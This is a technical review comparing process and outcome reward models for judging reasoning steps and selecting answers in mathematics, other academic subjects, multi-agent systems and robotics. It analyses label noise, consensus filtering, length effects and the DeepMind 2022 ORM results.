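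This matters much more for ProcessBench, which compares each score with a fixed threshold, than for best-of-8, which compares solutions to the same problem. A PRM that gives all eight solutions low scores because the problem is hard can still rank them correctly.

In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for this error in the labels themselves. They had four open models continue the ProcessBench solutions eight times from each step, then compared the resulting labels with the human labels. Some labels placed the first error too early, mainly on problems that the continuing model rarely solved. Others placed it too late, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the model correcting the mistake before going on. The stronger Qwen models produced these late labels mostly on problems they usually solved.

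The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data accepts nearly every Omni-MATH solution, so Monte Carlo labels do not always make a PRM raise too many alarms. Weak overall results are still common. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), for example, reports an average F1 of 27.7 for its own PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels.

### Right answers with flawed steps

Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation. Solving models often reach the right answer through flawed steps, and best-of-N counts such solutions as successes. A PRM that overlooks the flaws therefore scores better on best-of-N than one that catches them.

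To establish the first part, they sampled solutions from the 7B Qwen model, randomly picked some with right answers and had people check the steps. The checkers found errors in 5.1% of these solutions for GSM8K, 11.9% for MATH, 27.4% for OlympiadBench and 43.4% for Omni-MATH. The rates rise with difficulty, as they did when annotators built ProcessBench. They also depend on what counts as a flaw. For example, the annotators for *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) counted missing essential steps but could disregard small slips that did not affect the answer.

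The rest of the argument can be put into a formula. Suppose a fraction a of the sampled solutions are sound, a fraction b reach the right answer through flawed steps, and a fraction c reach a wrong answer. A verifier accepts every sound solution, a fraction f of the flawed ones with right answers, and a fraction w of those with wrong answers. If there are many samples and the choice among accepted solutions is random, then

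$$\text{best-of-}N\text{ accuracy} = \frac{a+bf}{a+bf+cw}, \qquad \text{share of chosen solutions that are sound} = \frac{a}{a+bf+cw}.$$

This extends a result by Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, who divide solutions into only two classes. Take a = 0.3, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5:

| Verifier | Accepts flawed solutions with right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Best-of-N accuracy | Chosen solution is sound |
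|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict about steps | 0% | 20% | 75% | 75% |
| Judges the answer | 100% | 20% | 83% | 50% |
| Careless throughout | 100% | 40% | 71% | 43% |

A verifier that ignores flaws only when the answer is right gains eight points on best-of-N, while the share of its chosen solutions that are sound falls by a third. Ignoring flaws regardless of the answer doesn't help, because the verifier then accepts more wrong answers too. Zhang and colleagues' argument therefore holds only if the PRM is more lenient when the answer is right, as one would expect of a PRM that has learned value.

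The effect may still be small in their data. A strict PRM loses a point only if every right answer among the eight samples comes from a flawed solution. If flaws occur independently at OlympiadBench's rate of 27.4%, that happens 27% of the time when one sample has the right answer, 8% when two do and 2% when three do. Flaws probably cluster on the same problems, so the true figures are likely to be higher. Among the best-of-8 benchmarks with a measured rate of flawed solutions, OlympiadBench has the highest, so the effect on the human-label PRM should be largest there. Yet that PRM scored 44.0% on OlympiadBench, slightly ahead of the judge-label PRM at 43.7% and the Monte Carlo PRM at 43.6%.

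Zhang and colleagues also tested PRMs directly on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer and at least one wrong step. The Monte Carlo PRM found the first wrong step in 22.2% of them, the judge-label PRM in 26.2% and the human-label PRM in 38.2%. Of the eleven PRMs mentioned above, only the two that Zhang and colleagues released exceeded 50%, with 53.9% for the 7B version and 58.1% for the 72B version.

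These percentages are averages that weight four benchmarks equally, although GSM8K contributes only seven solutions and Omni-MATH 259. One GSM8K solution therefore moves the average by 3.6 points. The 72B PRM found the error in two of the seven, the 7B PRM in three and a 7B PRM from the company Skywork in four. If every solution counts equally, the 72B PRM rises to about 66%, while the Skywork PRM falls from 27.8% to about 17%. The overall pattern is the same with either weighting, but small differences between the averages mean little.

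The two released PRMs catch the most flaws in solutions with right answers and also do best on best-of-8, which is evidence against the idea that leniency helps. Agrawal and colleagues also found that a stricter PRM did better. They trained on pairs of right and wrong next steps, which cut the share of wrong steps that the PRM accepts on PRMBench, another test of step scoring, from 69.3% to 47.1% and raised best-of-N accuracy. A PRM that overlooks fewer errors seems to gain more by avoiding wrong answers than it loses by rejecting right answers reached through flawed steps.

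### When the last step gets the lowest score

Zhang and colleagues next asked where in a solution each PRM gives its lowest score. A single low score has a large effect on the product and fixes the minimum, so its position gives some idea of what drives the choice of solution. Their counts cover all the best-of-8 samples from the 7B Qwen model:

| PRM | Source of step labels | Lowest score is at the last step (%) |
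|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM, stage 1 | derived from an outcome model | 54.6 |
| EurusPRM, stage 2 | derived from an outcome model | 52.9 |
| Math-Shepherd | Monte Carlo | 44.5 |
| Skywork 7B | not stated | 42.2 |
| Skywork 1.5B | not stated | 30.9 |
| Qwen, PRM800K data | human | 26.8 |
| Qwen's released 72B PRM | Monte Carlo and judge agree | 18.0 |
| Qwen's released 7B PRM | Monte Carlo and judge agree | 17.5 |
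| RLHFlow (DeepSeek) | Monte Carlo | 17.3 |
| Qwen, Math-Shepherd data | Monte Carlo | 9.8 |
| RLHFlow (Mistral) | Monte Carlo | 9.1 |

Four PRMs give the last step the lowest score more than 40% of the time, compared with the 10% expected by chance in a ten-step solution. Since the last step usually contains the answer, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these PRMs score the outcome rather than the process. They attribute this "process-to-outcome shift" to optimizing PRMs for best-of-N.

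The table does not establish that cause, because it compares finished models from different teams, and Zhang and colleagues do not measure how much each team tuned for best-of-N. The two EurusPRM models have the highest figures but the lowest best-of-8 averages of all eleven models, 61.6% and 62.0%, which would be odd if they had been optimized for that test.

Outcome-based labels, the obvious alternative explanation, cannot account for the high figures alone. Three of the four PRMs above 40% have such labels, and the fourth's labels are unknown, but the three PRMs with the lowest figures have them too. The figure is 44.5% for the original Math-Shepherd PRM but only 9.8% for the PRM that Zhang and colleagues built on their Qwen model with the same data. On that Qwen model, human labels gave a higher figure than Monte Carlo labels (26.8% against 9.8%), the opposite of what this explanation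 predicts. The base model or some detail of training must matter a great deal.

A low last score can also be reasonable. If a PRM estimates prefix correctness, its scores should tend to fall as a solution goes on, because each new line may contain a mistake or expose an earlier one. If it estimates value, a solution with a wrong answer should score zero by the last line, because it can no longer recover. Majority voting gets 66.2% of these problems right on average, so roughly a third of the samples probably end in a wrong answer, and a perfect value model would give its lowest score at the last step in about a third of them. A PRM can therefore behave like an outcome scorer in this way without having been tuned for best-of-N.

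The Math-Shepherd PRM's low scores at the end of solutions may partly reflect where the lines appear, whatever they contain. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) altered solutions in ways meant to leave their correctness unchanged and measured how five PRMs responded. The Math-Shepherd PRM was the most sensitive to changes in position.

The position of the lowest score also doesn't show how much lower it is than the others. A solution with nine scores of 0.99 and a final 0.98 counts towards the shift, though the last step hardly affects the overall score. If the last score determined which solution wins, using it alone should give about the same accuracy as using all the scores. For the stage 1 EurusPRM, the last score alone gives 58.8%, compared with 61.6% for the product and 62.5% for the minimum. The earlier scores evidently still matter in the PRM with the largest apparent shift.

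To separate the causes, one could train PRMs from the same base model on the same solutions, using Monte Carlo labels for half of the PRMs and judge labels for the other half. From each run, one would keep the version that does best on best-of-N and the version that does best on ProcessBench. If tuning causes the shift, the versions chosen for their best-of-N scores should show it with either kind of label. If the labels cause it, both versions from each Monte Carlo run should show it.

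Editing solutions would test the remaining explanations. Changing only the final answer of the algebra solution from 14 to −14 would show how strongly the last score depends on the answer. Adding correct but unnecessary lines before the answer would show whether the score depends on position. Counting solutions with right and wrong answers separately would also help, since a low last score is a fault mainly when the whole solution is correct.

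### Keeping only the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy they call consensus filtering, which keeps a solution in the training data only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge place the first error at the same step. If a good first line gets a bad Monte Carlo label because the problem is hard, the judge will usually mark the line correct, and the filter will drop the solution. The same happens when the model continuing a solution repairs an error that the judge has marked.

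About 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed the filter. The PRM trained on them scored 65.7% on best-of-8, between the scores of the PRMs trained on the full set, and 46.3 on ProcessBench, almost the same as the judge-label PRM's 46.5. So the filter reduced the training data needed but did not improve on the judge's labels alone. It did not reduce the labelling work, because both labelling methods had to be run on every solution first.

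In a larger run, Zhang and colleagues filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million. F1 rose from 40.2 to 66.5, and best-of-8 accuracy rose from about 65.4% to 67.2%. They do not report a PRM trained on judge labels for all 3 million, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from requiring agreement and how much from using a judge on more data.

Those figures are for hard labels. With soft labels, F1 rose only to 49.3 and best-of-8 did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that soft labels blur the distinction between right and wrong steps, because a correct step on a hard problem gets a label well below 1. In a related test on the unfiltered data, they raised the number of successful continuations a step needed to count as correct. Between the most lenient setting and the strictest, F1 fell from 40.2 to 29.5 and best-of-8 from 65.5% to 64.4%. A stricter cut-off brings the labels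 closer to measuring how easy the problem is to solve from that step.

Ding and colleagues argue that filtering with a judge essentially passes a large model's ability to find errors on to a smaller one. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the released 7B PRM has a higher F1 (73.5) than its 72B judge (61.2). Requiring agreement with the Monte Carlo labels may have removed some of the judge's own mistakes.

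The Qwen study's own method uses no judge. It labels only solutions to problems that the labelling model usually gets right, and it softens the labels just before the first apparent error, where Monte Carlo labels are least reliable. With 197,000 solutions, the resulting PRM reached an F1 of 59.1, compared with 56.5 for the human-label PRM. It still raised false alarms on hard problems, passing only 53.1% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions.

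Ding and colleagues also compared several PRMs on the same set of solutions from four benchmarks, scoring each solution by its minimum step score. Their PRM and the released Qwen 7B PRM both reached 70.1%, even though their F1 scores differed by 14 points. The human-label PRM reached 69.3%, majority voting 68.7% and the PRM with Math-Shepherd data 68.3%.

The released Qwen PRM does well, but not perfectly, on other tests of steps. It scored 68.0 on *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), the highest of any PRM but below every general-purpose language model tested. Agrawal and colleagues found that it recognized 95.4% of correct steps on PRMBench but only 30.7% of wrong ones.

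When used to pick the best of eight answers, the released 7B PRM averaged 67.6% accuracy in the original comparison, 1.4 points above majority voting. On solutions from the 72B Qwen model, it scored 69.9%, just below majority voting at 70.2%. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* later reported slightly higher average best-of-N accuracy than the 7B PRM on MATH problems, using less step-level training data.

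A stronger baseline for the 72B PRM was an ORM of the same size, also from the Qwen family. The PRM's F1 on ProcessBench is about twice the ORM's, but their best-of-8 averages are almost equal: 69.3% for the PRM and 68.9% for the ORM on the 7B model's solutions, and 70.7% and 70.8% on the 72B model's. With 64 samples per problem, the ORM led by 60.5% to 59.2% over six benchmarks. That lead comes entirely from AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where the ORM picked four more correct answers than the PRM. The PRM is a point ahead on average over the other five benchmarks.

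Good step scores should help more in guiding a search than in choosing among finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues had a 7B general-purpose Qwen model propose eight candidates for each next step and always continued from the one that the 72B PRM scored highest. This gave 66.6%, while using the ORM to choose among eight finished solutions gave 66.5%. They suggest that value may be a better guide for the search, because a correct step may not lead to a correct answer.

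## Step scorers and answer scorers compared across fourteen domains

Most comparisons of PRMs with ORMs use mathematics problems, for which human step labels already exist. Subjects such as law and medicine have few such labels, so a PRM for them usually has to learn from a language model's judgements. Lee and colleagues tested whether PRMs trained this way still choose better answers than ORMs. Their discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM in mathematics, but the two performed about equally across fourteen subjects, where a generative ORM beat both. They attribute the PRMs' weaker results to long solutions, noisy labels and training that ignores everything after the first error, though their data support some of these explanations better than others.

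### Four verifiers on shared base models

The study compares discriminative and generative versions of both the ORM and the PRM. In each comparison, all four verifiers start from the same base model. Most of these base models are small ones that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. All four verifiers are tested on whether they recognize or select solutions with the right final answer, which is role transfer for the PRMs.

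The mathematics verifiers were trained on PRM800K. For the fourteen subjects, the training data are 84,098 solutions that Llama-3.1-8B wrote for 5,750 MMLU-Pro questions. To label the steps, *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3.1-70B to look for the first bad step in each solution, then discarded everything after it.

The judge was given the reference answer and told to mark a step as bad if it contradicted that answer, was off topic, was hard to verify or was headed for a dead end. When Zeng and colleagues checked 90 solutions by hand, they agreed with 83% of the judge's passes and 70% of its objections. They estimate that about 75% of the solutions are labelled correctly. When the judge had neither the reference answer nor the definitions of a bad step, they agreed with 7% of its passes.

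These step labels contain much of the outcome label, since a solution with a wrong answer should nearly always have at least one bad step. Llama-3.1-8B gets about 50% of the test questions right, and the judge found no bad step in 44% of the training solutions, so the two kinds of label probably agree on most solutions, which alone would make a PRM and an ORM behave alike.

To train the generative verifiers, Lee and colleagues had a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, write four checks of each solution. They kept a check for the ORM if its verdict on the answer was right, and for the PRM only if its verdicts matched the step labels up to the first error. The ORM is also prompted to verify solutions "step by step", so only its training labels make it an outcome model. It can note a mistake and continue checking whether the solution corrects it, while the PRM learns to stop at the mistake.

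### Results in mathematics and beyond

For the mathematics test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 16 solutions to each GSM8K and MATH problem. The discriminative PRM picked correct answers more often than the discriminative ORM. With a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, the discriminative ORM did worse than majority voting. Both generative verifiers did better than the discriminative ones, and the generative ORM was slightly ahead of the generative PRM.

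The mathematics ORM was trained on whether every step was correct, although it was tested on final answers. It therefore learned the same strict standard as the PRM, but only the PRM was trained on where each solution went wrong. For the fourteen subjects, the ORM's labels came from the final answer, so moving beyond mathematics changed those labels as well as the subject matter and the source of the step labels.

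The table shows best-of-16 accuracy on 2,063 MMLU-Pro test questions. The verifiers use a 14-billion-parameter base model, and the discriminative PRM scores each answer by its lowest step score. The ceiling is the share of questions for which at least one of the 16 answers is right.

| Model that wrote the solutions | Majority voting | Discriminative ORM | Discriminative PRM | Generative ORM | Generative PRM | Ceiling |
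|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 48.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 83.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.5 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 70.1 | 67.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 70.0 | 64.3 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.0 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 76.0 | 73.8 | 90.2 |
| Average | 59.1 | 65.6 | 65.4 | 69.2 | 65.5 | 83.5 |

The generative ORM scores highest in every row, 2 to 5 points above the next best verifier. Lee and colleagues say the generative PRM lags behind the other three, which is true for small samples. With four solutions per question, it averages 60.9%, against 62.1% for the discriminative PRM and 62.5% for the discriminative ORM. With sixteen, it catches up with both and scores higher than they do on the solutions from Gemma and the larger Llama model.

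The generative ORM's lead comes from combining outcome labels with written-out checking. Neither explains the lead alone, because the discriminative ORM has the same labels and the generative PRM also writes out its checks. However, the generative ORM takes more than 100 times as long to score one solution as either discriminative verifier.

The pattern is the same with two other base models, and changing the training settings barely improved the PRMs. Without further training, the generative ORM also came first on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal exam questions, both generative verifiers clearly beat the discriminative ones. The generative ORM led the generative PRM on SmolLM3's solutions and roughly matched it on Gemma's. Lee and colleagues left out the other solving models because they did worse than random guessing on those exams.

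Discriminative verifiers may need more data. When Lee and colleagues trained a separate verifier for each subject, both discriminative types performed much worse, with the ORM declining slightly more than the PRM. The generative verifiers declined only a little and sometimes improved.

### Right answers after a wrong step

A PRM whose training stops at the first error gets no examples of solutions that recover. The minimum rule makes this worse, because once one step has scored badly, later steps can't raise the solution's score. Lee and colleagues tested the effect on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, and the PRMs did particularly badly on them. Increasing the base model from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs and made the PRMs worse.

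These must be the 521 solutions that Zhang and colleagues used in the Qwen study to test whether PRMs catch flawed reasoning, since 521 is 15.3% of 3,400. That study gave a PRM credit for finding the wrong step, whereas here the PRM loses credit for rejecting the solution. Every solution reaches the right answer through flawed reasoning, so a perfect judge of prefix correctness would reject them all and get an F1 of 0. The larger PRMs may do worse here because they are better at the task they were trained on. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that larger PRMs follow the assumption in their training more closely.

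The ORMs' success is harder to interpret. The mathematics ORMs had also learned to reject any solution with a wrong step, so accepting these solutions goes against their training. They may be overlooking the errors. But they do rely on the reasoning to some extent, since their performance drops when steps from other solutions replace the original ones.

Lee and colleagues call these solutions "aha" cases, after the moments when a reasoning model detects its own mistake. But ProcessBench records only the first wrong step and whether the final answer is right, so the algebra solution with two cancelling sign errors would also qualify, as would a solution with a mistake in a line that later steps don't use.

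Tests by Yang and colleagues showed that PRMs also reject many successful corrections, but this problem can be at least partly fixed. Their own PRM, whose labels count a successful correction as right, picked a right answer 81.6% of the time when choosing among 64 solutions to each MATH problem, compared with 77.8% for the next best PRM. It also had the highest F1 on individual steps, 0.83 against 0.77. The labels may not fully explain these results, because this PRM was also trained on solutions from the model that wrote the test solutions.

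Reasoning models may repair their mistakes less often than the length of modern solutions suggests. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that what these models write after first reaching a candidate answer mostly confirms that answer and seldom corrects it. However, the analysis does not count mistakes that a model corrects before that point.

### Why length might hurt a step scorer

Longer solutions give a PRM more chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps, the mistakes are independent, and one flag is enough to reject a solution. The share of sound solutions that it rejects is then

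$$1-0.98^{5}\approx 10\%\ \text{for five steps},\qquad 1-0.98^{20}\approx 33\%\ \text{for twenty}.$$

To keep the twenty-step figure at 10%, the PRM could flag only about 0.5% of sound steps.

False alarms do less damage in best-of-N. If four of the sampled solutions are sound and have twenty steps each, the chance that at least one has no false alarms is about 99%. In practice, false alarms probably cluster on the same difficult questions, which would lower that figure. Still, a PRM that is poor at accepting or rejecting long solutions one at a time can be useful for choosing among them.

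Lee and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. They measure a verifier's error as the difference between the logarithm of its predicted probability that a solution is correct and the logarithm of the true probability. For a PRM that multiplies its step scores, the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the total error Δ is the sum of the errors at each step. They assume that:

- the random part of the step errors has an average variance of at least σ²;
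- errors more than k steps apart are uncorrelated;
- nearby errors can partly cancel, but no pair has a covariance below −ρ, and σ² is greater than 2kρ.

For a solution of T steps, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2k\rho)\,T.$$

The expected squared error thus grows at least in proportion to length. If σ is 0.1 and the errors are uncorrelated, the PRM's probability will typically be off by a factor of about 1.25 after five steps and 1.56 after twenty. For a generative PRM, random variation in the written checks adds to σ². The corresponding theorem for ORMs gives an upper limit on the squared error that does not depend on T.

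The ORM theorem is less informative than it looks because it follows immediately from its assumptions. Lee and colleagues assume that the ORM's average error is constant and that the variance of its error has a limit independent of solution length. The proof does not show that an ORM judges a sixty-step solution as reliably as a five-step one.

The PRM theorem does not apply to the PRMs in the experiments either. The proof multiplies step scores, but the discriminative PRM in the main results uses their minimum, and the generative PRM gives a single final verdict. The proof also assumes that a correct final step implies correct earlier steps, which rules out solutions that recover from an earlier error, though these are supposed to be part of the problem. The product and the minimum also performed nearly equally on MMLU-Pro, whereas the product should have done clearly worse if accumulated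 errors did much harm.

The measurements give partial support to the claim about length. When Lee and colleagues grouped MMLU-Pro solutions by number of steps, from one or two up to 162, the PRMs' F1 at recognizing right answers fell considerably relative to the ORMs' as solutions got longer. For best-of-N, they compared each subject's average solution length with the verifier's gain over majority voting:

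| Verifier | Correlation between solution length and gain |
|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 0.316 |
| Discriminative PRM | −0.058 |
| Generative ORM | 0.399 |
| Generative PRM | −0.608 |

With only fourteen domains, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the generative PRM's correlation does. The discriminative PRM is the verifier closest to the one in the theorem, and its gain is practically unrelated to length.

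### Noisy labels and missing long solutions

The generative PRM's trouble with long solutions may come from its training data. The filter kept a check only if it agreed with the machine-made labels on every step up to the first error, and a long solution has more steps where the two can disagree. The filter kept 28% of the PRM's checks and 51% of the ORM's. In engineering, where the loss of long solutions was worst, it kept 13.5% of the PRM's and 37% of the ORM's.

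Lee and colleagues measured the resulting mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which here is the average number of steps by which solution lengths in the training set would have to change to match the test set. The distance was 0.2 before filtering. After filtering, it was 0.5 for the generative ORM's data and 3.1 for the generative PRM's. In engineering, it was 12.7 for the generative PRM's data. In mathematics, filtering the PRM's data reduced the distance from 2.8 to 1.6.

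The generative PRM tended to gain less over majority voting in subjects with a larger mismatch (a correlation of −0.625). Missing training examples could explain this, but many of those subjects also have long solutions, which are difficult to judge, and the correlation can't separate the two effects.

A more direct test used a looser filter that no longer required agreement on every step. This raised the share of surviving checks to 45.5% and reduced the mismatch to 2.0. Best-of-16 accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B's solutions rose only from 64.3% to 64.8%, while the generative ORM reached 70.0%. The loss of long solutions therefore seems to explain little of the gap, unless the remaining mismatch causes most of the harm.

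The discriminative PRM needs no written checks, so filtering them does not affect it, but wrong labels do. Lee and colleagues randomly flipped step labels in PRM800K and measured how well the resulting PRMs recognized correct answers on GSM8K. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to the flips, and the generative PRM was less so. A language model's labeling mistakes are unlikely to be random, however. If the judge always marks the same kind of sound argument as wrong, a PRM can learn to do the same.

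Relabelling the steps with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which replaced about 60% of the labels, improved both PRMs slightly across the fourteen domains. The discriminative PRM rose from 65.6% to 66.6%, about a point ahead of the discriminative ORM, and the generative PRM gained 0.6 points. Nobody compared Gemini's labels with human ones, so these results do not show how well a PRM would do with clean labels.

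### Separating the role from the labels

Some of these difficulties come from the PRM's role. If a PRM scores prefix correctness, it will reject right answers reached after a wrong step, however good its labels are. If one low score is enough to reject a solution, longer solutions will be wrongly rejected more often. In principle, a PRM that estimates value and scores a solution by its last step avoids both problems.

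The near-tie between the discriminative verifiers is weaker evidence about the role, because it depends on step labels that are wrong for perhaps a quarter of the solutions and come from a judge that had seen the answer. One could test whether the subject matter or the labels removed the PRM's advantage by relabeling the PRM800K solutions with the same judge and training the mathematics ORM on final answers. If the PRM lost its lead there too, the change of subject would not be needed to explain the result.

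The training methods also limit the conclusions. Lee and colleagues trained only adapters (small sets of added weights) and left the base models unchanged. They expect the same pattern with full training but did not test it. They also left out verifiers with access to tools and generative verifiers trained by reinforcement learning. They recommend a discriminative PRM when solutions are short, labels are clean and speed matters, and a generative ORM for long solutions or mixed subjects if there is enough compute.

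### Code, science questions, teams of agents and robots

PRMs trained on step labels from mathematics do not reliably help in other subjects. Zeng and colleagues used existing mathematics PRMs to weight votes among 16 solutions to MMLU-Pro questions. Qwen's PRM improved on majority voting by 4.8 points in mathematics and by an average of 0.7 in the other subjects. The Math-Shepherd PRM gained 1.7 points in mathematics and 0.4 in the others. Both did better in physics and chemistry, where much of the reasoning is mathematical, than in history or philosophy.

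Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared a PRM and an ORM, both trained on mathematics, code and chat. The PRM had Monte Carlo step labels for mathematics but only final labels for code and chat. When choosing among 64 solutions, the PRM beat the ORM on MATH problems with both 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it did better than the ORM at 9 billion and worse at 32 billion. On GPQA, a set of science questions, it did worse at 9 billion and better at 32 billion. Hou and colleagues conclude that a PRM needs step labels for every kind of task it will judge, but they did not test this, since none of their PRMs had step labels for code or science.

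How the verifier is used can matter as much as the subject. In *MASPRM*, Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025) studied small teams of language-model agents that pass messages to one another in a fixed order. Each message is a step, and the PRM learns to estimate each message's value from searches that reward only the final answer. The baseline was an ORM trained on the same searches. They tested on GSM8K, MATH, general-knowledge questions from MMLU and logic questions from LogiQA.

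In a tree search, the PRM beat the ORM on all four benchmarks, by 2 to 3 points with 1.5-billion-parameter verifiers and by 4.1 to 14.5 points with 7-billion-parameter ones. When the verifiers weighted votes among five finished answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter ORM matched the PRM or beat it by up to 1.2 points, while the 7-billion-parameter PRM beat the ORM by only 1.2 to 4.1 points. Yazdani and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, because an ORM learns to choose among finished answers but a search repeatedly needs scores for unfinished work.

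In robotics, judging a whole attempt and following its progress are quite separate abilities. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. A good step scorer has to lower its score when a robot undoes its own progress, for example by knocking over a shelf it has just filled.

RoboReward, a model that grades finished attempts from 1 to 5, was among the best at picking out successful ones. Complete successes were about twice as common in the top tenth of attempts by its scores as in a random selection. But when it graded unfinished attempts, it was the worst of the specialized evaluators at detecting lost progress, with an F1 of 0.07. VLAC-Cut, which learned from examples of progress, failure and recovery, was the best at this among the specialized models using a single camera, but its F1 was only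 0.27.

VLAC-Cut did poorly as an outcome scorer. Liang and colleagues collected failed attempts in which the robot made the right movements without the required effect, or put an object in the wrong place. VLAC-Cut gave at least half of these a final score as high as that of a typical success.

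## An outcome model that agreed with step labels: the DeepMind study of 2022

Using an ORM to score steps looks less promising than using a PRM to pick answers, because an ORM's training labels never show where a solution went wrong. Still, the first result, from Uesato and colleagues' DeepMind study, was encouraging. Their ORM's predictions after each step matched human step labels more often than they matched the outcome labels used to train it. Much of that result, perhaps all of it, could arise even if the ORM had not learned to check steps. The study's better evidence comes from how the ORM chose among solutions with the same answer.

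### Two verifiers with a shared start

Uesato and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on the human-written solutions to GSM8K's school word problems. They then had it write 96 solutions per problem to train the ORM. After every step, the ORM predicts whether the final answer will be right, so every step of a solution has the same label and the output estimates value.

The PRM makes its predictions at the same points, but it learned from the 1,560 annotated solutions described earlier, which cover 530 problems and 9,856 steps. Because this dataset was small, the team started the PRM from the ORM's weights and trained it further at a lower learning rate. The two models are therefore unlikely to behave very differently.

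The team measured agreement on a separate set of 162 solutions with 913 steps, for which they collected duplicate labels and settled the annotators' disagreements themselves. In both sets, they annotated three solutions per problem and used only problems that majority voting had answered incorrectly. This concentrated the annotation budget on difficult problems, but it also means the agreement figures cover only those problems.

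### 85% against 77%

Averaged over all steps, the ORM's predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that an ORM can learn to recognize correct steps more easily than it can work out the answer internally and compare it with the one given. Spotting an error in one line of arithmetic is easier than solving the whole problem, which the ORM would have to do without a reference answer or written working. Before fine-tuning, the underlying model got 77.7% of the problems wrong on a single attempt, even when it could write out its steps.

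That may be right, but there is a simpler explanation. Suppose a solution has five steps and the first mistake is in step 4. The values in this table are invented for illustration:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome label | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Step label | correct | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect |
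| Good estimate of value | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Resulting prediction | correct | correct | correct | incorrect | incorrect |

At step 1, the mistake has not happened yet, and most continuations would avoid it. No verifier can predict from that step that this solution will go wrong. An ORM that estimates value well, as its training objective rewards, will therefore predict "correct" for three steps and "incorrect" for two. These predictions match all five step labels but only two of the five outcome labels, even though the ORM was trained on outcome labels and never on step labels.

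To see how much of the gap this could explain, note that a prediction matches both labels or neither wherever the two labels are the same. Only the steps where they differ can produce a gap. If the labels differ on a fraction d of the steps, and the ORM matches the step label on a fraction u of those, then

$$\text{gap} = du - d(1-u) = d\,(2u-1).$$

The selection of problems makes such steps common. When majority voting fails on a problem, at most half of the samples reached the right answer, so most of the 162 solutions probably end in a wrong answer. Suppose 90 do, and each has two sound steps before its first mistake. Two is a reasonable guess, since Zheng and colleagues found that many of the first errors in ProcessBench's GSM8K solutions fall within the first four steps. The labels then differ on 180 steps, about 20% of the total. The ORM would need to match the step label on only 70%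 of these to produce the full eight points, because 0.20 × (2 × 0.70 − 1) = 0.08.

Errors that nobody could foresee are therefore enough to explain the whole gap, though the selection of problems counts against this explanation. The solving model usually fails on these problems, so a perfect estimate of value would start below 0.5 and match the outcome label on the first step or two. A real ORM cannot predict exactly which problems the solving model will fail on, so it probably starts higher, but how much higher is unclear.

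The ORM still seems to have responded to errors. In the same invented scenario, a verifier that predicted "correct" at every step would match at most about 64% of the step labels, well short of 85%. But a good estimate of value would also drop after a mistake, so the comparison over all steps can't distinguish an ORM that has learned value from one that has learned to judge steps.

### The last step alone

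At the last step, the model has no later steps to predict. A solution with a wrong answer contains a wrong step by definition, so the outcome label and the step label differ only when a solution reaches the right answer through flawed steps.

Uesato and colleagues give this comparison in an appendix. Both agreement rates were slightly higher than they were over all steps, and the ORM still matched the step labels more often than the outcome labels. It must therefore have rejected more of the flawed solutions with right answers than it accepted, even though its training labels marked all such solutions "correct". Uesato and colleagues conclude that the ORM tends to predict whether the whole solution is correct, not just whether the answer is.

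This is more informative than the headline figures because unforeseeable errors can't explain it, but it is based on few solutions. If the gap at the last step is also about eight points, it corresponds to 13 of the 162 solutions.

A verifier that rejected every solution could also produce this pattern. Suppose that 77% of the solutions had wrong answers, 8% had right answers but flawed steps, and 15% were entirely sound. The verifier would then match 85% of the step labels at the last step and 77% of the outcome labels. These proportions are invented but plausible for problems that the solving model usually gets wrong.

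The DeepMind ORM was clearly not as crude as that. When the team used it to choose answers on the GSM8K test set, the error rate fell from 22.3% under majority voting to 14.8%, so it must have picked some right answers that the majority missed. But even a milder tendency to underrate right answers on hard problems would favor the step labels. To tell whether this happened, one would have to know how often the ORM rejected right answers with flawed steps and how often it rejected right answers with sound steps.

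### Choosing among solutions with the same answer

A better test compares the ORM's scores for solutions that reach the same answer. Uesato and colleagues did something close to this with their verifiers. For each problem, they sampled 96 solutions and picked an answer by the kind of score-weighted vote described earlier. They then returned the highest-scoring solution with that answer. Their majority-voting baseline returned a random solution with the most common answer.

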